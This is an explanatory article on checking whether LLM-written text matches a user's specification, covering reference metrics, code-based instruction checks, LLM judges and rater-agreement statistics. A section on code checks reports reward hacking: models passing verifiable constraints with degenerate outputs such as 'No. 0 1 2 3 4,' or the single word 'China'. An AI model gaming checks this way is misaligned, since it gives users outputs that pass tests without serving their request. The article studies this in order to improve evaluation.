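# Checking whether open-ended LLM text matches a user's specification

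## Why no formula measures whether a text matches its specification

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text, such as emails, product descriptions, lesson plans and stories, in answer to a written request. The person asking usually has something fairly definite in mind, so someone has to check whether the text fits. A request for free text has a huge number of acceptable answers and no answer key. Checking is mechanical for some other programs, such as a spam filter, which picks one of two labels. Once people have settled the right labels, anyone who computes the filter's accuracy gets the same number, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out.

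The *specification* is the user's description of the text they want, including any character, style or behaviour it should show. *Operationalizing Specifications, In Addition to Test Sets for Evaluating Constrained Generative Models* (Raunak, Post and Menezes, 2022) uses the word more broadly, for any expression of what a user intends a program to do. A *requirement* is one condition in the specification, which a text can meet or fail. The *output* is the text the model produces, and the *match* is how fully the output meets the requirements.

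### A lighthouse keeper and six requirements

Suppose a parent types this:

> Write a bedtime story of at most 150 words for a five-year-old, told by a lighthouse keeper who is lonely but never says so. No villain. End with a question.

The specification splits into six requirements.

| Requirement | What it takes to check it |
|---|---|
| The story has at most 150 words | Code |
| It ends with a question | Code |
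| A lighthouse keeper tells it | A reader, who will rarely hesitate |
| It has no villain | A reader, who will rarely hesitate |
| It suits a five-year-old as a bedtime story | Judgement |
| The keeper's loneliness shows, but the keeper never states it | Judgement |

Even the nearly factual requirements leave some room for interpretation. Two readers will nearly always agree on who is telling the story, but they might disagree about whether a gull that steals the keeper's sandwich counts as a villain. The loneliness requirement is harder to check because the story must convey loneliness without the obvious words for it. A search for "lonely" would catch a keeper who says "I am lonely" but miss one who says "nobody ever visits me", which many readers would count as saying the same thing.

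Match is different from quality. A superb story about pirates would match this specification badly, and a flat story could meet all six requirements. *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) reports ratings of 1,056 stories written by people and ten story-generating systems for 96 prompts. Three paid raters scored each story from 1 to 5 on relevance (how well it matched its prompt), coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. Relevance correlated only weakly with the other criteria. Its rank correlation with surprise was 0.16, where 1 would mean that both criteria put the stories in the same order and 0 that the orders are unrelated. Coherence and engagement correlated at 0.62. The figures may be different for current models, since the systems were of the GPT-2 generation and all averaged below 3 for relevance.

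### Comparing an output with a reference text

The best-known automatic scores come from translation and summarising, where an evaluator can ask a person to write a good answer (the *reference*), then measure how closely a program's answer resembles it.

BLEU, the usual score in translation, computes the share of the output's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the reference. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) explains that each n-gram in the reference can be matched only once, that very short outputs lose marks, and that evaluators typically take the geometric mean of the shares for runs of one to four words. ROUGE instead computes the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the output. The paper that introduced it, *ROUGE* (2004), describes comparing outputs with ideal summaries that people wrote.

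Now imagine that an evaluator has written a reference for the lighthouse request, and it begins like this:

> Every night I climb ninety-one steps and light the lamp. Then out come two cups, just in case.

A model produces a story with this opening:

> Hello, little boat! You are the first since Tuesday. I waved until my arm got tired.

Either would do nicely. Both keepers are lonely, neither says so, and a five-year-old could follow both. But the openings have only "the" and "I" in common. Two of the model's sixteen words occur in the reference, a share of 0.125, and none of its two-word runs do, so the geometric mean is zero and BLEU with it. ROUGE for single words is 2 out of 18, or 0.11. Compare a lazy rewrite of the reference:

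> Every night I climb ninety-one steps and light the lamp. Then out come two cups, because I am lonely.

This one completely fails the loneliness requirement, but fifteen of its nineteen words match the reference. Its BLEU score is about 0.77 and its single-word ROUGE score is 0.83, both far higher than the scores of the text that meets the specification.

Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore to cure part of this problem. Their example is the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore replaces each token (a word or piece of a word) with an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the token and its context, so that tokens with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. Each token then pairs with the most similar token in the other text. Let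 $r_1, \dots, r_m$ be the embeddings of the reference's tokens and $o_1, \dots, o_n$ those of the output's, each scaled to length one, so that the product $r_i \cdot o_j$ measures how similar two tokens are. Then:

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j}\,(r_i \cdot o_j) \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{i}\,(r_i \cdot o_j) \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

R is the average similarity between each reference token and the output token most similar to it. P is the average similarity between each output token and the reference token most similar to it. F combines R and P.

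That handles synonyms but does little for the two keepers, because waving at a boat and setting out two cups are different events, and both are right. Almost all the words in the lazy rewrite still find a match. The offending clause is only four of its nineteen words, so averaging over tokens dilutes its effect. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on translations and image captions from 363 systems, where it agreed with people better than older scores did. In those tasks, an output is supposed to have roughly the same content as the reference, but a bedtime story isn't supposed to match a reference that closely.

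All three formulas take a reference and an output, but not the specification. Raunak and colleagues describe a reference as only one concrete way of expressing a specification, and the same input can have several equally plausible outputs. Ten references would help a little more than one, but the survey *Open-world Story Generation with Structured Knowledge Enhancement* (2022) suggests that there may be infinitely many ways to make a story good.

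Measurements on stories agree with the argument. In *UNION* (2020), BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.03 on a collection of five-sentence stories and 0.12 on longer ones. MoverScore, an embedding score of the same family as BERTScore, reached 0.15 and 0.16. *OpenMEVA* (2021) adds that a system with a slightly better BERTScore can easily be one that people rate as significantly worse. Those ratings concern stories in general and not their fit to a prompt, so they bear on match only indirectly. Chhun and colleagues did measure fit, and tried 72 automatic scores against it. Story by story, the three that tracked relevance best used no reference at all, and the best of them reached a correlation of 0.43. (Comparing the output with the prompt instead of a reference is a reasonable idea up to a point. Past that point it rewards an output that repeats the request.)

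Automatic scores can rank whole systems fairly well when averaged over many stories. When Chhun and colleagues compared systems instead of single stories, one version of ROUGE correlated at 0.80 with relevance. That helps a team choosing between two models, but not a parent with one story. *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (2024) finds very low correlations for BLEU and ROUGE but good ones for COMET22 and UniEval. Researchers trained those two scores on human evaluations, which makes them closer to small artificial judges than to formulas.

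### What code can check

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, used no reference texts. Their benchmark (a fixed set of test items), IFEval, has 541 prompts with 25 types of requirements that a short program can test, such as a word limit, a given number of bullet points, no commas, or an exact closing phrase. They chose such requirements because an instruction like "write with a funny tone" has no clear standard.

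Even these checks can give the wrong result. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the phrase in bold, a plain text comparison fails because of the asterisks that mark bold type. So Zhou and colleagues report a strict score and a loose one. The loose check also tries versions of the output without bold and italic marks, without the first line (which may be "Sure, here it is:") and without the last line, and passes the output if any version passes. In late 2023, GPT-4 met every requirement in 76.9% of prompts by the strict check and 79.3% by the loose one. The loose check could pass a lighthouse story that breaks the specification. A 160-word story could fall under the limit once its first line is removed, and a story that ends with "Good night." on a separate line would pass as ending with a question if the line before it was one.

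Scores on IFEval rose quickly. By July 2025, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) reported in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that models as small as two billion parameters scored above 80%. They introduced a replacement, IFBench, with 58 new types of requirement. Leading models of the time scored below 50% on it, which suggests that developers had been fitting their models to IFEval's 25 types. IFBench is harder than IFEval but similarly limited. Pyatkin and colleagues included only requirements for which they could easily write a check in Python, and they acknowledge that users also ask for things that software can't simply verify.

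For the lighthouse story, code can check the length and whether the text ends with a question. An output of only "Is the lamp on?" passes both checks, even though it isn't a story.

That sounds like a silly case, but capable models do produce outputs of this kind. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, a strong open-weight model, a request that it answered with a substantial explanation. Three LLM judges gave that answer an average of 9.33 out of 10. Then Yoon and colleagues added the requirement that the answer contain exactly five numbers. The model returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passed the check and averaged 2.00 from the judges. (They call the judges' rating "response quality", but it measures how well the output answers the request, so it is nearer to match than to quality as defined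 above.)

Training can widen the gap. Developers often reward a model for passing the same checks, so it learns to produce whatever passes. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way on the training set that accompanies IFBench, and its median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and later to 18. Given a prompt for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911–12 revolution, with no word used more than four times, the model wrote only "China" and got full marks.

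Code checks are still useful because they take little compute and give the same answer every time. Raunak and colleagues built seven of them for machine translation. One checks physical units, and this kind of check can catch a German translation that tells people to stay six metres apart instead of six feet. That error would barely change an overall score. But the researchers concede that nobody can list every possible error in advance, so the checks will miss some.

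### What the specification leaves unsaid

Suppose a story meets all six requirements, including the one to end with a question, and its last line is "Do you know the capital of Norway?" The parent presumably wanted a question about the keeper to talk over before lights out, but the specification doesn't say that. Whether a text does what the user meant but didn't write is separate from whether it matches the specification and from how good it is.

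*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites linguistics research that treats gaps like this as a common feature of human language. For *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements, and checked the outputs against all of them. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average. Still, in 41.1% of cases the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. This share was highest for format requirements, such as opening with a summary (70.7%), and lowest for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as a warning about the weather (22.9%).

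The guesses also changed between model versions. When the prompt didn't ask for text that was easy to skim, GPT-4o's outputs were 48% less likely to have that quality than those of a version released a few months earlier. Specifying every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem, because performance fell by up to 19% as prompts included more requirements. The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and the stronger ones guessed better, so today's models probably guess better still.

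An evaluator who measures match should mark the Norway question as meeting its requirement. The fault is in the specification, and the parent can fix it by adding one clause. The opposite view is defensible when any competent writer would have filled in what the specification left out, so it helps to decide which view to take before scoring starts.

### People, rubrics and LLM judges

Four of the six lighthouse requirements still need a reader. The simplest method is *manual inspection*, in which a person reads the output beside the specification and decides whether they match. People use it because a reader can see at once what the second cup is for. It is slow and costs money. Chhun and colleagues allowed 90 to 120 seconds per story and paid $0.28 for each rating, or nearly $900 for three raters and 1,056 stories. These were short stories that needed no expert. Raschka notes that readers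 may also interpret a criterion differently or favour a familiar style of writing. Developers often cut the cost by glancing at a few outputs, a "vibe check" that Yang and colleagues consider unsustainable when models and prompts keep changing.

A *rubric* is a written set of criteria for scoring an output, often one per requirement. With a rubric, several readers answer the same questions, and their answers show which requirement failed, which a single overall score could hide. The drawback is the work of writing it. ComplexConstraints, a benchmark with expert-written rubrics, has 10 to 40 criteria for each prompt and only 75 public prompts. Goldstein and colleagues think this dependence on experts limits the benchmark's size and its use in new fields.

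An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted or trained to score text. Most recent benchmarks with open-ended requirements use one because it can apply a rubric to thousands of outputs for far less than human readers would cost. But LLM judges make mistakes. Goldstein and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators and got an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a dozen judges on criteria that other LLM judges had disagreed on. Balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 0.5, ranged from 0.56 to 0.85. The top figure is probably too high, because it belongs to OpenAI's o3, which also helped set the reference labels. Raschka advises testing a judge against a smaller set of outputs that people have reviewed, criterion by criterion, before trusting it with the rest.

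## How agreement between raters is measured

Testing a judge against outputs that people have reviewed produces two sets of labels, one from the judge and one from the people. Several common statistics summarize the agreement between them as a single number, and the same judge can look excellent by one statistic and useless by another.

Suppose people read 100 lighthouse stories and mark the "no villain" requirement as met in 90 of them. Judge 1 answers "met" every time. Judge 2 confirms 86 of the 90 and catches 6 of the 10 violations. It therefore has four false alarms and four *missed violations*, cases where a rater marks a requirement as met but the reference label is "not met".

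| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Met requirements confirmed, out of 90 | 90 | 86 |
| Violations caught, out of 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.56 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.05 | 0.56 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.78 |

*Percent agreement* is the share of outputs to which both raters give the same label:

$$p_o = \frac{\text{outputs with the same label}}{\text{all outputs}}$$

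Many studies treat the judge as a virtual annotator and report this figure, according to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024). In this case, the figure for a judge that ignores the story is only two points lower than for one that reads it.

*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by handing out labels at random, each in their usual proportions. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of outputs that the two raters mark as met, then:

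$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} \qquad p_e = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

For Judge 1, $p_e$ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, which equals its observed agreement, so kappa is 0. For Judge 2, $p_e$ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.10 / 0.18 = 0.56.

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between two ratings of the same output, and $D_e$ is the average distance between any two ratings in the whole collection. For yes/no labels, the distance is 0 or 1. On a five-point scale, a gap of three points can count for more than a gap of one. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) note in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that alpha can be calculated for any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing, which helps when each person reads only part of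 the set.

*Balanced accuracy* treats the human labels as correct and averages two success rates:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{met requirements confirmed}}{\text{all met requirements}} + \frac{\text{violations caught}}{\text{all violations}}\right)$$

Judge 1 gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, the same as a coin. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that this is the right statistic for choosing a judge, and their argument takes two lines. Let $x$ be the true share of a model's outputs that violate a requirement, $c$ the share of violations the judge catches, and $f$ the share of good outputs on which it raises a false alarm. The judge then reports a violation rate of $y = cx + f(1-x)$, so the difference it reports between two models is:

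$$\Delta y = (c - f)\,\Delta x$$

The factor $c - f$ is Youden's J, and balanced accuracy is $(J+1)/2$. For Judge 2, J is about 0.56. If one model violates the requirement in 10% of its outputs and another in 30%, Judge 2 flags 10% and 21%, which keeps the models in the right order but shrinks the gap from 20 points to 11. Judge 1 flags no violations for either model. Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Picking the judge with the highest balanced accuracy selected the best one for ranking models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy.

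Judge 2's balanced accuracy is still imprecise because half of it depends on ten stories. Catching six violations out of ten is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%. An evaluator who wants a more precise figure needs to find more violations, because adding good stories won't help much.

### When one label dominates

Kappa depends on how common violations are, even when the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. If Judge 2 kept those rates on outputs from a better model, one that violates the requirement only 2% of the time, its percent agreement would rise to 95% and its balanced accuracy would stay at 0.78, but its kappa would drop to 0.30. Random labelling in the same proportions would agree 93% of the time. A judge can beat that by at most 7 percentage points, and Judge 2 loses most of those to false alarms on the many good outputs. Geijer and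 colleagues conclude that kappa values can be compared between studies only in broad terms.

Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, give a real case in which three evaluators sorted 57 clinical trials by whether they randomized individuals or whole communities. Observed agreement was 0.842 and kappa 0.042. They recommend Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. With two labels, and $\pi$ as the average share of outputs that the raters mark as met, it is:

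$$p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

The chance-agreement term in AC1 never exceeds 0.5 and shrinks as one label becomes more dominant, so AC1 stays close to percent agreement. For the clinical trials, AC1 was 0.881.

Gwet's argument for AC1 is that kappa's chance term treats every rating as a guess, when most raters plainly weren't guessing. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) presents this objection along with a reply from Kraemer and colleagues, that high reliability is hard to reach when the cases are nearly all alike. The reply seems stronger for checking requirements. AC1 is 0.89 for Judge 1 and 0.90 for Judge 2, which is nearly a perfect score for a judge that never catches anything. The clinical trials also look different on inspection, because one evaluator labelled no trial as a community trial while the others labelled four and six. The three therefore never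 all agreed that a trial belonged to this rare category.

The same thing happens with human annotators of AI output. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa was 0.000 on subsets where one of two annotators chose the most common label every time, and the paper relies on AC1 and percent agreement as evidence of strong reliability. That annotator may have been careful, but we can't tell from the labels whether they would have noticed an error. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning that AC1 replaces kappa's model of chance agreement rather than repairing it. A low kappa on lopsided labels is best read as a sign that the sample has too few violations to test whether annotators would notice them.

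Agreement figures also depend on which items they include. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which people pick the better of two answers or call a tie. Percent agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, and 85% agreement. Chance correction explains only part of that gap, since 85% agreement on an even two-way choice would give a kappa of about 0.70. The percent agreement figures also leave out comparisons that people called ties, while the kappa figures apparently include them.

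### Scores on a scale

Many judges give a score from 1 to 5 instead of a yes or no. Suppose a person scores four stories 1, 2, 3 and 4 for how well they show the keeper's loneliness, and a judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5.

*Spearman's rho* replaces the scores with ranks and correlates the ranks. *Kendall's tau* takes every pair of outputs and compares the number of pairs that both raters put in the same order ($C$) with the number they put in opposite orders ($D$). Without ties, with $n$ outputs and $d_i$ the difference between the two ranks of output $i$:

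$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} \qquad \tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Rank correlation and Pearson's correlation are both 1 in the example, although the two raters never give the same score. Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, but it does not change when one rater scores every story higher by the same amount. The raters can still disagree about which stories pass. If the pass mark is 4, the person passes one story and the judge passes two.

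Ties are another difficulty. Rating 100 outputs on a five-point scale inevitably gives many of them the same rank, and Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond correlation* that statisticians still dispute how well rank correlations work when there are many ties.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between outputs. It has a version for absolute agreement and one for consistency:

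$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{outputs}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{outputs}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}} \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{outputs}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{outputs}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The consistency version of the ICC ignores how strict each rater is, so it is 1 for the four stories. The agreement version is 0.77. An ICC can also describe either one rater or the average of several. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, three reviewers graded 15 model-written solutions. The same grades gave an ICC of 0.69 for a single reviewer and 0.87 for the average of three. Geijer and colleagues warn that an ICC is impossible to interpret without its settings.

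The simplest remedy for a hidden shift between raters' scores is to report it. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people and two small judge models score 300 answers from 0 to 100. On average, Llama-3-8B scored 23 points higher than the people and Qwen2.5-7B 9.5 points higher. The models' scores also correlated weakly with the people's, with Pearson correlations of 0.28 and 0.34. Yet when Tiwari ran each judge three times, Llama gave identical scores for 97% of answers and Qwen for 92%, so a judge's consistency across runs is not evidence that it agrees with other raters.

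Comparing alpha with Spearman's rho can show whether raters differ only in strictness or also rank the samples differently. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, three judges scored the same samples. If they had differed only in strictness, alpha would have been low and rho high. The two statistics were nearly identical, so on the metrics where agreement was low, the judges also ranked the samples differently.

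### The human baseline

A judge's kappa of 0.56 can only sensibly be evaluated against the *human baseline*, which is how well one human rater agrees with other humans on the same items. Human raters also disagree, through carelessness, ambiguous instructions or honest differences in interpretation. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) makes a fair comparison using labels for rubric violations. The judge's kappa with individual annotators was 0.71, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.76.

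Researchers often compare an automated judge with the average of several human ratings, but compare the human raters with each other individually. This makes the judge look better relative to the humans, because averaging cancels out some of each person's errors, so the average is easier to match than one person's rating.

Suppose three people rate a set of stories, any two of them correlate at 0.50, and a judge behaves exactly like a fourth person, with the same amount of random error. The judge correlates at 0.50 with each of the three but at 0.61 with their average. A paper that reports 0.61 for the judge and 0.50 for the humans makes the judge look better than people, even though it is equivalent to another human rater. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) uses this kind of comparison and concludes that its judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. A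 judge that only matches the human figure in this comparison is probably somewhat worse than a person.

The correction is to put a human through the same test. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, hold out one rater, compare that person's scores with the median of the remaining raters, and repeat this for every rater. In the example above, the held-out person would score 0.58 against the average of the other two, which removes most of the judge's false lead. (The rest comes from averaging two people instead of three.)

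He and colleagues applied this to three published benchmarks of text about software, or of code itself. In the first, three people rated each of 1,163 summaries of code. In the second, six people rated each of 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to a change, for how well they say what changed and why. In the third, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. For each benchmark they took the best judge that the original study had reported. These are some of the results, all as Krippendorff's alpha:

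| Ratings | Humans with each other | Judge with the median of all humans | Held-out human with the median of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries, content (Java) | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Code summaries, content (Python) | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Commit messages, what changed | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages, why it changed | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

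The usual comparison, between the first two columns of figures, puts the judge ahead of people in the last two rows, but the judge scores below the held-out human in both. It scored below the held-out human in all nine comparisons by He and colleagues, though the gap was only 0.03 on "why" and was not statistically significant on readability.

They then grouped the items by how much the humans agreed. Elangovan and colleagues had introduced this step after finding that an overall score can hide two opposite results. On a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Claude 3 Sonnet's alpha with the human majority was 0.72, slightly above the 0.70 among the humans. The model's alpha was lower than the humans' on the 58% of items where all the human labels matched (0.83 against 1.00) and higher on the disputed items (0.37 against 0.04).

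He and colleagues found the same pattern, and using a held-out rater didn't remove all of it. On the code summaries where all three people gave different scores for content, GPT-4-turbo still led the held-out human by 0.43. Selecting summaries on which these people disagreed guarantees low agreement among them and gives any new rater an advantage, so the lead doesn't establish that the model judges better than humans. To test this effect of selection, He and colleagues put a human in the judge's place and selected items on which the other two raters disagreed. The human led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by 0.26 and 0.30 under the same selection.

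Selecting items can also inflate agreement, because raters who gave identical scores on the selected items agree perfectly by definition. When unanimous commit messages were chosen using only the other raters' scores, the held-out human's alpha fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why". GPT-4's alpha was still significantly lower on both, so selection alone does not explain its weakness on clear cases.

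Newer judges did not consistently do better. He and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, plus two methods that combine several model ratings. Each agreed with the human median more closely than the original best judge in at most four of the nine comparisons. Opus 4.8 scored 0.54 against GPT-4's 0.41 on "what changed", but 0.60 against GPT-4's 0.75 on "why". The comparison somewhat favours the older judges, because the original studies had picked them as the best on these same items. Some of the criteria, such as readability, also concern quality more than how well the text matches the specification. Even so, a judge evidently still needs to be checked on the criterion at hand, even when it is a stronger model.

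A baseline also depends on who did the rating. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) used one judge to score 1,600 news summaries and compared the scores with those of two panels that had rated the same summaries. The judge's average correlation was 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers weren't answering at random, since one of them correlated at 0.62 with the average of the others. But the experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's scores did. A claim that a judge agrees with humans therefore means little unless the report says who the raters were.

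### Single outputs and whole systems

Raters can agree on how systems rank without agreeing on single outputs, and the reverse is also possible. Averaging over many outputs cancels random errors, which is why ROUGE could rank story generators tolerably well while being a poor guide to any one story. The formula from Collot and colleagues implies that a judge with mediocre catch rates still ranks two models correctly if it makes the same kinds of mistakes on both.

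*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) measured both kinds of agreement on the same data. Five judges compared 4,000 pairs of answers from nine systems, and each pair also had one vote from a real user. Every judge had low agreement with the users on individual pairs, with a median kappa of 0.22. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of 0.27, but its ranking of the systems reversed 2 of the 36 pairs of systems in the human ranking, for a Kendall's tau of 0.89. GPT-6 Luna reversed 15, for a tau of 0.17. Han and Kim had predicted that the median tau would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67. The votes record which answer a user preferred, not whether it matched a specification, and a single user's vote is a noisy label, which lowers kappa even for a good judge. The spread between judges is still a reason not to assume that errors will average out.

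A judge's errors don't average out when they favour one system. Suppose model A meets a requirement in 90 of 100 outputs and model B in 86. A judge labels all of A's outputs correctly but passes eight of B's violations, perhaps because B's style hides them. The judge agrees with the human labels on 96% of the 200 outputs, but it ranks B first, with 94 passes to A's 90.

Replacing the judge can also shift scores up or down without changing the order of the systems, as happened in *BenGER*. A stable order is fine for choosing a model, but it doesn't help decide which outputs pass a fixed mark. Even for choosing a model, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which concerns search engines, cautions that a high rank correlation does not show that a judge can separate strong systems whose differences are small but meaningful.

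## Reading outputs by hand

Evaluators test a judge against labels that people assign by reading outputs. How useful those labels are depends on which outputs the readers saw, what they knew about them and how closely they read.

### A careful reading, step by step

Suppose a company with a story app has 2,000 stories written to the lighthouse specification, half from its current model and half from a possible replacement. It wants to know how often each model meets the specification.

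The first step is to draw a random sample of stories from each model by numbering them and having a computer pick. People who choose examples themselves tend to take the ones at the top of the list or one that a colleague found funny, and these don't reliably represent the rest.

Someone who won't be reading then removes the models' names and shuffles the stories together, because knowing the author can change a rating. In *Revealing the source*, people rated replies to emotional problems, some written by humans and some by ChatGPT. When they didn't know who had written each reply, they rated ChatGPT significantly higher for authenticity, practicality and professionalism. When the same people rated the same replies with the authors named, they rated the human replies higher for authenticity, and ChatGPT higher only for professionalism. Some of the change may come from rating everything twice,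 but hiding the names takes almost no effort.

The reader checks one requirement at a time, with the specification open, and copies out the words that decided each judgment. Otherwise, an overall impression of the output can influence every judgment. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) included some outputs that a model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as off topic, but they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the prompt.

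When a story fails, the reader notes what went wrong in plain words, without choosing from a list. The notes on the lighthouse stories might look like this, with the last column added later:

| Story | Note | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | "Nobody ever visits me." He's told us, just without the word | Loneliness stated in other words |
| 11 | "The sea is my only friend." Same problem? | Loneliness stated in other words |
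| 17 | Wife and three children in the kitchen, all very jolly | No loneliness to show |
| 23 | "Luminescent", "melancholy" | Too hard for a five-year-old |

Grouping the notes is a standard technique in social science. Open coding gives each note a short label, and axial coding sorts the labels into broader themes. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) did this with interview transcripts. They labelled single sentences, grouped the labels for each person, then merged the groups across people. When the notes describe failures, the company can use the size of each group to decide what to fix first.

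A second reader then repeats the work without seeing the first reader's labels. The two work out how often they agreed before discussing their differences, because seeing each other's labels can raise agreement. SummEval, the collection of 1,600 news summaries on which Narayanan compared a judge with two panels, is an example. Its three experts rated the summaries twice, and the second time they could see each other's first scores. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The second round may well have produced better labels, but 0.71 doesn't measure how much the experts agree when they rate independently.

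It also helps to plant a few stories with known failures, to check that the readers are paying attention. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), the researchers spent almost £800 on crowdworkers, screened them, ran several pilots and paid a bonus for passing a simple, visible attention check. Only 24% passed, while two language models, Gemma 3 and o3-mini, both did. The paper advises against using crowdworkers for long texts that need subjective judgement. That advice may be too general, since the crowdworkers hired by Hosking and colleagues rated the misplaced outputs lower more than 97% of the time.

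Most developers skim the outputs instead. Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners, who all began by scanning a table of 100 outputs to see whether they looked reasonable. Two graded outputs before choosing any criteria, but stopped after five to ten. Another later wished the software had made everyone look at 20 or more first. Skimming will catch a model that writes in the wrong language, but it can't show how often less obvious failures happen, and it can make a prompt seem better or worse than it is. Shankar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people abandoned potentially good prompts after a single bad output.

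### How many outputs to read

Suppose the reader finds no failures at all. If the true failure rate is $p$, a randomly chosen output passes with probability $1-p$, and $n$ of them all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Outputs read, with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
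|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Thirty good stories in a row are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that fails one time in eleven would produce such a run about 6% of the time. Reading three hundred is much better, but it would take each reader seven and a half to ten hours at the 90 to 120 seconds per story that Chhun and colleagues allowed their raters.

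The same formula gives the number of outputs someone has to read for a given chance of seeing a failure at least once. For a 95% chance, they have to read 59 outputs if the failure affects 5% of them, and 149 if it affects 2%.

Samples that contain failures also give imprecise estimates. Three failures in 30 are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 2% to 27%, and six in 30 are compatible with 8% to 39%. A company that reads 30 stories from each of two models and finds three failures in one set and six in the other can't tell which model is better.

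All of this assumes that the outputs are a random sample of the ones that matter. Three hundred stories from one prompt are a good guide only to that prompt. If the company rewrites its prompt to fix problems the readers found, it needs a new sample of stories.

The calculation also holds only if the reader notices every failure. A reader who notices only a share $c$ of them finds none in the sample with probability $(1-cp)^n$, which divides the upper limit by $c$. If $c$ is 60%, finding no failures in 300 outputs gives an upper limit of 1.7% instead of 1%. The planted failures also give a rough estimate of $c$.

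### Criteria drift

A form covers the failures that its author expected, and it also influences how the people who fill it in judge the outputs. In one comparison by Hosking and colleagues, some crowdworkers gave outputs only an overall score, while others first checked for a list of errors. The second group's overall scores followed the listed errors more closely. This is a problem only when the list is incomplete. A careful reader using a form may then miss the cheerful wife and children in story 17, because the form has no question about whether the keeper had any reason to be lonely.

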